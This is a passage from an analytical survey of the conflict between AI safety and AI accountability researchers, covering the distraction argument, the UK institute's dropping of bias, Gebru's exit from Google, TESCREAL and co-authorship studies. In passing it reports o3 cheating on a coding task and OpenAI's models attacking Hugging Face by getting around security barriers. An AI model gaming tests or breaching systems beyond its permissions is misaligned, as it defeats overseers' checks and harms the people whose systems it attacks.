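Kasirzadeh tried to bring the reasons themselves closer together in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). People usually picture existential risk as sudden. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, writes that he means "a single decisive event", and excludes combinations of events that are merely bad in total. Kasirzadeh calls this the decisive type and adds an accumulative one, in which smaller harms, mostly those that people call ethical or social, gradually build up until they pass a critical threshold.

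For instance, surveillance might discourage protest, disinformation might leave voters unable to agree on basic facts, and officials might forget how to do the work that software has taken over. A society might survive any one of these, but all of them together might leave it unable to respond to a war or an epidemic that it could once have handled. Stix and Maas make a compatible point when they say that today's problems affect how vulnerable society will be to more advanced AI.

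The idea gives safety researchers a reason of their own to care about deployed systems. But it needs evidence that a threshold exists and that AI is moving societies towards it. That evidence will be hard to get, because societies have lived with a great deal of injustice without collapsing. Accountability researchers may also object that a man who stays in jail because of a bad risk score has been wronged even if his case brings nobody closer to disaster, and that a theory that counted only contributions to collapse would give him very little weight.

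### The distraction argument

According to the distraction argument, focusing on speculative future catastrophe takes attention and money from harm happening now. In a 2023 editorial quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, *Nature*'s editors made this argument and told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". A careless version treats public concern as fixed, so that every worry about extinction displaces a worry about bias.

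A better version of the argument concerns institutions. Ministers have limited time to speak about AI, and a new agency can hire only so many people. Ministers, journalists and donors also take cues from one another about which problems are serious. Once officials rank risks by severity, extinction comes first and a wrongly refused benefit claim falls to the bottom, so the agency hires biologists and computer security experts instead of discrimination lawyers. Companies have little reason to object, because rules about a future machine cost them less than rules about products they already sell. The argument doesn't require anyone to stop caring about bias.

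*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds the argument that attention to existential risk distracts from present harms largely unsupported. Concern about one danger of a technology does not always take attention away from others, and can draw attention to them. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, issued when extinction was much in the news, also dealt with bias, disinformation, fraud and job losses. The paper acknowledges that priorities can conflict. For example, removing biased and toxic material from training data may be urgent for someone concerned with present harm but useless to someone trying to prevent an AI takeover.

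The funding gap between the two fields does not prove displacement either. If effective altruists had not funded safety research, they might have spent the money on preventing another possible catastrophe, such as a pandemic, rather than on algorithmic audits.

### What the survey experiments found

Hoes and Gilardi tested whether reading about extinction makes people less concerned about present harm. They ran three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They registered their hypotheses in advance.

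Participants in three of the four groups read five headlines with short introductions. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ between groups in topic but not in tone. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how significant it would be if it happened.

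The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If they also distracted people from the immediate risks, ratings of those risks should have fallen.

| Rating of immediate risks | Experiment | Scale | Change after existential-risk headlines | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
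| AI's capability to cause them | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they happened | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they happened | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

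A P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their P values because they were testing many hypotheses at once. Only one of the seven changes is negative, and its P value is just above 0.05. The larger June experiment, in which every participant rated all the statements instead of one from each category, did not reproduce this fall. The June figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so a fall as large as the one in May would probably have shown up. But half the participants in May were British and none in June were, so the June result is weaker evidence about Britain.

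In June, people rated immediate risks above existential ones for both capability and likelihood, regardless of what they had read. This is good evidence against the careless version of the distraction argument, at least for the effect of reading five headlines in a single sitting. Years of alarming news might have a different effect.

The experiments are much weaker evidence about funders and governments. Participants could rate every risk highly, but a minister has to divide one budget among them, and the ratings didn't measure how officials use scarce staff or time. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes concluded cautiously that the discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of present problems. The safety-minded essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* went further and treated the experiments as a refutation of the whole claim.

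### Why Britain's AI institute dropped bias

The British government's AI institute is a better test of the institutional version, because its remit once covered both kinds of risk. *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the government's November 2023 announcement, described a remit ranging from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely. The following year, the institute reported that Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, was joining to lead its work on societal impacts.

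On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would study chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and a new team would work with the Home Office on crimes such as using AI to make child sexual abuse images.

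In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle says that the institute's scientists want to understand how AI could undermine human control, and that losing control of advanced systems would be "catastrophic". This contradicts Meyer (2025), who reported in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* that the institute also no longer seemed to be looking at the danger of AI running amok. The government therefore kept fraud and child abuse, which are happening now, and loss of control, which mostly lies ahead, but dropped bias, which is also happening now. Dividing risks into near-term and long-term cannot explain that choice.

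The change drew immediate criticism. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research group, cites scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and doubts that anyone else had a plan to deal with such harms. Ten days after the speech, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of Parliament's science committee that his department was handling bias elsewhere, through its Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance. So the government was still working on bias, but no longer through the body that tested unreleased frontier models.

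The government included bias in 2023, when it was hosting a summit largely about catastrophic risks, and removed it when Kyle was telling an audience in Munich that Britain would "reject the doomsayers". This timing is nearly the reverse of what we would expect if fear of extinction had pushed bias out.

Relations with Washington are a more likely cause. Meyer saw the change as part of a strategy of aligning with President Trump, whose administration opposed diversity and inclusion programmes. That same week, Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration from the Paris AI summit, where Vice President Vance said he had not come to talk about AI safety. TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* cites anonymous Labour sources who said ministers were holding back an AI bill to please the Trump administration. This evidence is circumstantial, and Kyle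 gave other reasons. He said the public expected such an institute to work on security, scientists should not decide what counts as bias, and businesses would adopt AI only if they trusted it. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start, which is hard to reconcile with its 2023 remit.

The institute was also easy to change. No legislation had created it, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes, so a minister could redraw its remit without a new law. It also depends on American goodwill. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes how, in September 2026, the White House reportedly asked the leading developers to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. Access returned after 17 days. The episode shows that a British minister who annoyed Washington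 risked losing the institute's access to new models, though it can't show what Kyle was thinking in 2025.

Safety researchers did not clearly gain from the change either. *Position* (2026) groups it with the replacement of the American AI Safety Institute later in 2025 and the renaming of the international summits from "Safety" to "Action" to "Impact". Each had its own cause, but together they moved public attention away from checking models for catastrophic risks before release. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) objects to putting security threats ahead of safety hazards at all, because attacks and accidents interact. For example, a military system that fails unpredictably is also easier for an enemy to exploit.

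The evidence is therefore against the distraction argument as the main explanation, though a weaker form of it may still be right. Kyle defended the new remit by saying that the institute's scientists should study "the most serious emerging risks". Safety researchers had spent years persuading governments to rank the dangers of AI by severity, and such a ranking makes bias easy to cut once a minister has another reason to cut it. Kyle's speech and letter do not show whether anyone in his department reasoned that way.

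## How did the disagreement become an open conflict?

The dispute over priorities turned hostile between 2020 and 2023. The hostility started with a fight between an accountability researcher and her employer, and that fight at first had little to do with AI safety.

### Gebru's exit from Google

On 2 December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, announced on Twitter that the company had forced her out. She had written "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper about the risks of large language models, with several Google colleagues and the linguist Emily Bender of the University of Washington. The subject was commercially sensitive because Google's search engine already relied on a large language model, according to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020).

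Gebru and Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, each described the dispute in an email to colleagues, and Platformer published both emails in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. Gebru wrote that she had told the company's publicity and policy staff about the paper before she began it, and had sent a draft to more than 30 researchers for comment. Then her manager's manager called a meeting at a few hours' notice and told her to retract the paper by 27 November. When she asked who objected and why, she learned only that her manager could read her a confidential document, and she wasn't allowed to know who had contributed to it.

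Dean wrote that Google needs two weeks to review a paper and had received this one a day before the conference deadline. The paper went to the conference before the reviewers had responded. The reviewers then decided that it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. According to Dean, Gebru replied with conditions, including that Google name everyone he and the vice president Megan Kacholia had consulted. If Google refused, she would leave and work out an end date. Dean said Google accepted her resignation.

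Gebru answered, "I hadn't resigned," in a tweet quoted in Information Age's *Google sacks AI expert over research paper*. She said she had asked for some conditions and planned to respond after her holiday. Vice's *Google's Firing of an Ethics Researcher Shows the Limits* reports that her manager, Samy Bengio, didn't know of any resignation.

The two accounts agree on more than the dispute over the word "resigned" suggests. Gebru had said she might leave, on a date she would negotiate. Google instead ended her employment immediately. According to Silicon UK's *Google Fires AI Researcher Timnit Gebru*, Kacholia's reason was that Gebru's email to colleagues was "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". Because Google chose the date and did so over her conduct, it came very close to firing her.

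Google's criticism of the paper is also open to doubt. MIT Technology Review obtained a draft with 128 references. Some were to the kinds of work Dean said the paper had neglected, though the draft argued that those efforts fell short. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. This suggests Google treated the paper unusually, but it does not establish why.

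More than 1,400 Google employees and 1,900 other people signed a protest letter. In February 2021 Dean apologised for how the company had handled Gebru's exit, according to *Google Overhauls Ethical AI Team*. NDTV reported that he also promised a clearer process for approving papers. Around the same time, Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell, who had also co-written the paper.

Bender, who had a tenured university post, feared "a chilling effect" on ethics research inside companies. Gebru and Mitchell had just seen how a technology company could treat research it did not like, and all three would soon be among the best-known critics of AI safety.

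### Effective altruism and the pause letter

Gebru criticized AI safety directly in December 2022, a month after the FTX bankruptcy had brought effective altruism unwelcome attention. In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (Gebru, 2022), she described effective altruism as overwhelmingly white and male, with "alarming levels of influence". She argued that its ideology now drove AI research and was creating a race to build harmful systems, "ironically in the name of 'AI safety'".

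The quarrel among effective altruists over Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI shows that some of them shared Gebru's worry about a race. But they were arguing about whether that grant was a mistake, while Gebru blamed the movement's whole way of thinking.

On 28 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories, who included Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, asked whether people should risk losing control of civilisation, and wrote that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders" (Daily Nous, *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems*, 2023). The letter eventually attracted over 30,000 signatures, according to Bristow and colleagues. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*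 reports that a few early signatures were fake, including those of Yann LeCun and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping.

The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots" in support, which annoyed the researchers who had written that paper. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell objected that nobody had defined "more powerful than GPT4" and said that ignoring present harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". She also said the letter's priorities benefited the institute's supporters. The Musk Foundation was the institute's largest listed donor in 2021, giving about €3.5 million.

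A fuller reply came on 31 March. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, listed three harms that they accused the letter of ignoring:

- Companies exploited workers and took other people's data to build their products.
- Synthetic text and images were spreading, which reproduced oppression and made information less trustworthy.
- Power was concentrating in a few hands.

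They blamed the omission on longtermism, the view that effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics. They called it "a dangerous ideology". They also objected to the phrase "powerful digital minds", because describing software as a mind encourages people to trust it and to blame it for what its builders did. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and the design of their models, and to answer for what those models produced.

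They had good reason to be dissatisfied with the letter, because a six-month pause on larger models would have changed nothing about the products already on sale or for the people who labelled data for them. They also rejected the idea that society must adapt to whatever the companies build. In their view, the race was "not a preordained path where our only choice is how fast to run", since companies had chosen it for profit and regulators could change their choices.

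But they went too far when they wrote that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms. They endorsed its proposal for watermarks to distinguish real from synthetic media, a remedy for the second harm on their list. They also agreed that unelected technology leaders should not make these decisions, and added that academics who depend on Silicon Valley's money shouldn't either. They wanted migrants, artists, gig workers and the people who filter disturbing model outputs to have a say.

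### One sentence about extinction

The next public statement, on 30 May 2023, was much shorter. Its signatories said preventing human extinction by AI should be a "global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics ...". Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 names, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Geoffrey Hinton.

A supporter who had also signed the pause letter argued in the forum thread *Statement on AI Extinction* that a single simple claim would attract a broader coalition. The supporter was pleased that the signatories included the philosopher David Chalmers, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and Taiwan's digital minister, Audrey Tang.

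The sentence was so brief that it required nothing of anyone. Altman could sign it and go on training larger models, which he could not have done if he had followed the March letter. This made it easier for critics to believe that companies liked talking about extinction. That belief explains much less well why McKibben and Chalmers signed, since they had no AI product to sell.

Some people looked for a position between the two sides. In *AI safety on whose terms?*, Lazar and Nelson (2023) criticised AI companies for investing in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from current systems. They took concern about advanced AI seriously enough to ask what a good safety agenda would include, and found the prevailing technical agenda inadequate.

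By then many of the complaints were about manners and motives, and neither side was inclined to assume good faith. Bristow and colleagues record that accountability researchers had called fears about AI a fetish, "pseudo-religious" and "wishful-worries", meaning problems that would be nice to have compared with the real ones. Safety researchers objected that insults were replacing arguments. Accountability researchers had heard people dismiss their work as "pet issues" or a bid for status. Some had lost their jobs over it, often at companies that later advertised their commitment to safety, and they had watched members of the safety community gloat over press coverage.

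### The TESCREAL argument

Gebru developed her suspicion of AI safety into a full theory in a 2024 paper with Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist. They argued that the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do almost any intellectual task, comes from a family of seven ideologies they called TESCREAL, an acronym of their names. The descriptions below follow *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* by Ozy Brennan, a critic of the idea.

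| Ideology or community | What its members believe or do |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to enhance themselves, for instance to live indefinitely |
| Extropianism | People should settle space and create, or become, many kinds of "posthuman" minds |
| Singularitarianism | People will create a superhuman intelligence in the medium-term future |
| Cosmism | Nearly the same as extropianism |
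| Rationalism | A community founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky that tries to reason and decide better |
| Effective altruism | A community that tries to do as much good as possible |
| Longtermism | Effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics |

*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarises how Gebru and Torres connect the TESCREAL ideologies to eugenics, the attempt to "improve" the human population by controlling who has children. The first wave began with Francis Galton in the nineteenth century. A second started in the 1990s, when genetic engineering seemed to offer improvements within one generation instead of many. They count these ideologies as part of the second wave because twentieth-century eugenicists developed transhumanism, and the others are closely tied to it.

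They also point to what the groups have in common now. Many people belong to several of them, and wealthy supporters such as Musk, Peter Thiel and Dustin Moskovitz fund their projects. Members tend to care a great deal about IQ, and some have praised Charles Murray, whose work on race and intelligence Gebru and Torres regard as scientific racism. Members also expect AGI to bring either paradise or extinction. Gebru and Torres argue that those who warn of disaster and those who promise utopia both keep attention on a machine that does not exist, and that both can use the word "safety" while building products that harm people. Silva and Oduro repeat the argument in 2026 and add that the fear of catastrophe gives believers a reason to build AGI first.

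In the abstract republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, Gebru and Torres also argue that nobody can properly test AGI for safety. Engineers can test a bridge or a translation program against its intended use, but a system meant to do everything has no defined use to test it against. This engineering argument may be the most important part of the paper, and it does not depend on the history of eugenics. Many safety researchers would share the worry but respond by looking for better tests.

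### What the family tree can prove

The link between eugenics and transhumanism is real. The biologist Julian Huxley was an ardent eugenicist and the intellectual father of transhumanism, according to the University of Fribourg. As late as 1962, he told a symposium that civilisation was "becoming dysgenic", meaning that people's inherited qualities were getting worse.

Transhumanists also helped found AI safety, since Yudkowsky's institute originally aimed to hasten the arrival of superhuman machines. Torres found further evidence in an email Nick Bostrom wrote in 1996, as a 23-year-old graduate student. Torres published the email in Truthdig's *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics* as an example of racism at the root of longtermism. Bostrom has apologised for the email.

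The rest of the genealogy is less solid. Effective altruists also fund malaria nets, and many became concerned about AI without accepting transhumanism, as Brennan points out. The worry about controlling machines goes back to Turing, Good and Wiener, and Stuart Russell and Bengio came to it as leading AI researchers. Yet when Bengio wrote about "rogue AI" in May 2023 and cited Bostrom, Gebru tweeted that Bengio had decided to "FULLY align himself with the #TESCREAL bundle", according to People of Color in Tech (2023). If citing Bostrom is enough to earn someone the label, readers can infer little from it about what that person believes.

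The word "eugenics" covers very different things too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eugenics* (2014) notes that its literal meaning, good birth, describes something all prospective parents might want, while its history includes forced sterilisation and Nazi mass murder. Someone can hope that medicine will let everyone live longer without endorsing coercion or a ranking of races. Gebru and Torres's evidence about present attitudes is therefore more important than their evidence about Huxley for showing that the worst parts of eugenics survived.

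Tracing AI safety's ideas back to eugenics, however accurately, could not show that AI is safe. *Against TESCREALISM* calls the argument a genetic fallacy, which means judging a claim by where it came from, and compares it to calling someone a eugenicist because a distant ancestor was one. Accountability research also draws on the work of a eugenicist. Galton developed correlation and regression, and ProPublica used a later form of regression to examine COMPAS. No one thinks this makes ProPublica's findings about black defendants suspect, because anyone can check the numbers.

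The origin of an idea matters more when people can't check it and have to rely on someone's judgement. METR's staff could watch o3 cheat on a coding task, so their politics don't matter there. But no experiment shows how much weight to give to people who may never be born, or whose values a powerful machine should follow. If a small group with a history of ranking people by intelligence makes these choices, outsiders have reason to examine its assumptions. That history is a good reason to include more people in the decisions, but it doesn't justify ignoring the group's warnings.

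Brennan defends part of the "TESCREAL" label on similar grounds. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research because he expects AI to kill everyone, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay will lead to deaths. Yet both assume the future will soon become very strange and that minds descended from humanity should spread through space. A medieval peasant who met a Republican and a Democrat would likewise notice how much they agreed about voting and free speech. The label can help an outsider see such shared assumptions, but Brennan thinks Torres is wrong to treat everyone who accepts one of the beliefs as if they accepted them all.

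Torres also argues that longtermists could justify almost any sacrifice now for the sake of trillions of future people. Brennan replies that most people who worry about AI expect the danger within decades and don't base their argument on a one-in-a-billion chance. Concern for future people is also a main reason to limit climate change, so it is not unique to them. Brennan concludes that the real disagreement is about facts, and that "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it". But people who agree about the odds of extinction can still disagree about whom to help first.

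### Whether there was a schism

Journalists and researchers often call this a split or a schism. Bender objects that the two groups were never one field.

She is largely right. Bristow and colleagues trace the accountability side to work on algorithmic bias, machine ethics, critical theory and the social study of science, and the safety side to problems of control and a community worried about existential risk. They find that in many cases the groups had never substantively interacted. The Montreal workshop and the San Juan meeting had drawn different groups of people, so the two sides had no shared institution to break up.

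Early connections, such as the San Juan agenda's attention to inequality and privacy, did not lead to a lasting collaboration. The two groups appear to have mostly ignored each other until 2022 or 2023, when language models became famous and both groups wanted the attention of the same journalists and ministers. Bristow and colleagues similarly say that the tensions had existed for years and became more visible through press coverage, open letters and social media.

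### The exchanges of autumn 2026

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models gave both sides something new to argue about. Safety researchers had been warning of such an event for years. Gebru thought that talk of models going "rogue" understated OpenAI's responsibility. "Can a bridge decide to collapse?" she asked in a September interview with WIRED, quoted by the Mastodon user Dave Moskovitz (2026).

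Houser (2026) makes the same case at greater length in *The Other AIs*. She calls superintelligence an "accountability sink", Dan Davies's term for something that absorbs blame so that no person has to take it. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" for the world. Houser accepts that it demonstrated a dangerous technology, but asks why the company's security was so lax.

Gebru's comparison is right about responsibility, since a company must answer for what it builds however the product behaves. It is less helpful for working out what happened. Engineers investigate why a bridge fell, and a model, unlike a bridge, can search for ways around a security barrier. Finding out why the models attacked Hugging Face would not excuse anyone at OpenAI, and it might make it clearer what the staff should have done.

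Gebru won a Right Livelihood Award, sometimes called the "alternative Nobel", for her work on AI's harms and hype. In a Democracy Now! interview broadcast on 1 October 2026, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight*, she accused Musk, Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei of marketing faulty products as "superintelligent" while lobbying for "self-policing and self-regulation". She said that existing laws could already make them liable, and that what was really happening was "regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

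This is a reasonable suspicion about any company that helps write its own rules. Houser adds a financial motive, since a slowdown might give some firms more time to raise revenue before going public. But the charge does not fit safety advocates who want to shut the industry down. Yudkowsky, for example, has called for an indefinite halt and for a treaty that would allow military strikes on countries that break it.

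Alex Turner, a safety researcher who had left Google DeepMind over its links to autonomous weapons, replied that extinction risk still matters more. The charge that talk of extinction is a corporate distraction is hard to apply to Turner, who was evidently not using it as an excuse to overlook what the company was doing.

In November WIRED asked ten experts about the real nightmares of AI, under a headline saying that the safety debate had "lost the plot". One of them, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, separated real safety concerns from "unsubstantiated extinction claims" and pointed to the established field of risk assessment, according to a summary on the institute's *Press* page. So at least some accountability researchers were now using the word "safety" for their own concerns.

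Political alliances were also shifting. On 19 October AI Now and the media organisation More Perfect Union held a People's AI Assembly in New York, where Mayor Zohran Mamdani argued that the rapid spread of AI was not inevitable and that officials should hold its makers accountable. The assembly drew on the political left, with speakers such as Naomi Klein and Arundhati Roy. Senator Bernie Sanders, also on the left, had visited Yudkowsky's institute earlier in the year, and Houser described him as a "newly-converted doomer".

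Even Torres and Yudkowsky now want some of the same things. In *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, Torres (2026) accuses companies of deploying "extremely dangerous technologies" without the public's consent. Torres has also supported a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, but the two would still have to agree on how to enforce it. Torres has condemned Yudkowsky's proposed military strikes because they could start a nuclear war, and Brennan doubts that a worldwide ban could work without some threat of force.

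## How separate are the two research communities?

The public quarrels involved a fairly small number of well-known people, but thousands of others work in the two fields. Two recent studies tried to measure how much contact the fields have with each other. One looked at who writes papers together, and the other at whether papers in one field discuss the other's ideas.

### Who writes papers with whom

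Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Nine of the conferences cover machine learning or language processing in general, and three, including FAccT, specialise in ethics or trustworthy AI. They drew up 114 keywords for safety, such as "reward hacking", and 102 for ethics, such as "disparate impact", and kept the papers that matched at least one. They then used a language model to remove papers whose main contribution was not to safety or ethics, which left 6,442.

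Roytburg and Miller also used the keywords to label each paper. They labeled the 2,874 papers with only safety keywords as safety, the 2,959 with only ethics keywords as ethics, and the 609 with both as mixed. They labeled each author based on all of that author's papers together. They then built a network linking people who had written a paper together. They left out anyone with only one paper in the collection, which reduced 20,690 authors to 4,564.

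Homophily is the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. In a co-authorship network, it can be measured as the share of links that join researchers in the same field. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chen work on safety and have each written a paper with the other two, which makes three links. On the ethics side, Dia has written with Eli, and Eli with Femi, which makes two more. Chen and Dia have also written a paper together. Five of the six links are within one field, so homophily in this example is 83%.

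The shortest path between two people is the one with the fewest links. From Ana to Femi, it has four links and runs through Chen, Dia and Eli, in that order. Every path between the fields runs through Chen and Dia, so if either of them left, no path would connect the fields.

The real network had almost the same homophily, 83.1%. Roytburg and Miller also found that the 5% of authors with the most co-authors, about 230 people, lay on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the fields. (Their abstract says 5% of papers, but the results are about authors.) They concluded that contact between the fields depends on a few people and would be easy to break.

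The result about the 230 people is weaker than it sounds. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random among the same authors, the top 5% still lay on 86.4% of the paths. Nearly all of the concentration therefore arises because some people have far more co-authors than others, and it would appear between almost any two groups in this network.

The two groups of authors are also less far apart than the word "schism" suggests. Five links or fewer connected 16.9% of the pairs made up of one safety author and one ethics author, against 21.5% with shuffled labels, so there is a real gap. But pairs of ethics authors were even less likely to be that close (15.0%), perhaps because the ethics side is itself a loose collection of disciplines.

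### How half the authors can be "mixed"

Of the 4,564 authors in the network, 1,233 had used only safety keywords and 1,003 only ethics keywords. The other 2,328, or 51%, had used both. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that 83.1% of collaborations join authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics".

The claim can't be right as worded. Two people who have worked exclusively in different fields can't have written a paper together, because the paper would fall outside at least one author's field. If the count had included only exclusive authors, homophily would have been 100%.

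Judging by the other published figures, Roytburg and Miller probably assigned each author with papers in both fields to the nearer side. Among links that involve a safety author, 73.5% stay inside safety, or 2.77 inside links for each link that crosses over. For ethics, 68.2% stay inside, or 2.14 for each crossing. Together that makes about 4.92 inside links out of every 5.92, or 83.1%. The sum works only if every author belongs to one of two groups. Under that rule, someone with three safety papers and two ethics papers would count as a safety researcher, and their work with other safety researchers would count as insular.

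The labelling also raises the figure because a joint paper counts toward the label of everyone who wrote it. Co-authors therefore tend to end up on the same side, especially if they have written only two or three papers each. Shuffling the labels does not correct for this.

The data also don't show that half the authors work in both fields. The safety keywords include "testing" and "validation", which could turn up in almost any machine learning paper, so an ethics researcher might count as mixed for having validated a model. In a trial on 225 papers, the keyword search wrongly matched 41% of irrelevant papers for safety and 56% for ethics. Roytburg and Miller added the language model to remove such papers, and it agreed with human readers more than 90% of the time. But the model only checked whether a paper belonged in the collection, and the keywords still determined whether the paper was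 classed as safety or ethics.

Silva and Oduro found 4,317 of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had labeled in their own collection and compared labels. Their method confirmed 81% of the ethics labels but only 27% of the safety labels. It classed most of the remaining "safety" papers as work on the reliability of ordinary models or as general machine learning. Much of this disagreement comes from definitions, since Silva and Oduro reserve "safety" for highly capable systems. But it also means that the 83.1% figure is weak evidence about people who study loss of control, because they are a small part of the group that Roytburg and Miller call safety researchers.

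The network also leaves out preprints, journals and forum posts. Safety researchers have long published on forums, and many accountability researchers write for law reviews or publish books. The people in the network are mostly computer scientists who go to the same conferences. Silva and Oduro counted papers at ten conferences and found that 97.1% of safety papers and 65.8% of ethics papers appeared at the general ones. The distance between a safety theorist who posts on forums and a legal scholar who studies accountability is probably greater than this network can show.

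### Would any two fields look like this?

Researchers in every subject work mostly with people who know the same things. *Author Multidisciplinarity and Disciplinary Roles in Field of Study Networks* (2022) notes that studies of co-authorship often find that researchers tend strongly to write with others in their own discipline. Even interdisciplinary researchers prefer partners with a similar combination of fields, according to *Mixing Patterns in Interdisciplinary Collaboration Networks* (2020).

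Mixed records are also common across computer science. Biryukov and Dong (2010), in *Analysis of Computer Science Communities Based on DBLP*, divided the field into 14 areas and looked at 2,623 authors who had published at leading conferences for at least ten years. About 71% had worked in more than one area. However, these authors' careers were longer than the six years that Roytburg and Miller covered.

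If links formed at random across two groups of similar size, about half would stay inside a group, so 83.1% is well above chance. But a preference for close colleagues would raise this figure for any pair of fields.

Roytburg and Miller's figures show that the two fields are distinct, but not that they are unusually far apart. To test that, someone would have to apply the keyword method to another pair of neighbouring fields, such as computer vision and language processing.

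### Four ways of treating the other field

Researchers can answer another field's arguments without ever meeting its members, and writing papers together doesn't guarantee that they will engage with those arguments. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) therefore examines the papers themselves, using a collection of 3,555, roughly half from each field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh released a much-revised analysis in October 2026.

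A language model read each paper and gave it two scores from 1 to 4. The engagement score measures how directly the paper discusses the other field's positions, and the integration score measures how far it treats the two fields' concerns as connected. Scores of 3 and 4 count as high, and the combinations of high and low scores give four modes of engagement. The percentages below are shares of each field's papers, excluding 19 papers whose full text was unavailable.

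| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Ethics | Safety | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 96.0% | 94.8% | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 1.4% | 2.7% | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 1.2% | 2.1% | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 1.5% | 0.3% | 32 |

Papers classed as compartmentalised coexistence cover both fields' concerns without discussing what the other field thinks. Critical bridging papers work through the disagreements towards a joint approach, and radical confrontation papers reject the other field's way of seeing the problem. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to fall into this last group. Some argued, for example, that fears about loss of control assume abilities that deployed systems often lack. But this comparison is based on 26 ethics papers and six safety papers, and open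 hostility was rare in both fields.

The figure of 95.4% for disengaged papers may overstate how separate the fields are, because the definition is strict. An ethics paper that uses an alignment method, or a safety paper that measures fairness, still counts as disengaged unless it discusses the other field's positions or connects the two fields' concerns. Most technical papers in any subject solve a narrow problem without discussing the outlook of a neighbouring field. About 40% of the safety papers and 25% of the ethics papers referred to the other field, though usually in passing.

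The percentages also rest on uncertain scoring. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers by hand and measured their agreement with the model using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's explanations wherever the scores differed and changed their own score if they found its explanation persuasive, which raised the figures to 0.68 and 0.62. This probably corrected some human mistakes, but the final agreement is therefore not an independent check of the model's scores.

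They checked all 172 papers that the model had first put in one of the three rare modes, but only 100 of the thousands it had classified as disengaged. Even if they had found no mistakes among those 100, as many as 3% of the disengaged papers could be misclassified. That would be about 100 papers, enough to change the sizes of the rare modes considerably, though more than 90% of papers would still be disengaged.

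### Which problems they share

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also sorted the papers by the risks and remedies they discuss and found that the fields often study the same problem for different reasons.

| Shared problem | What ethics papers tend to study | What safety papers tend to study |
|---|---|---|
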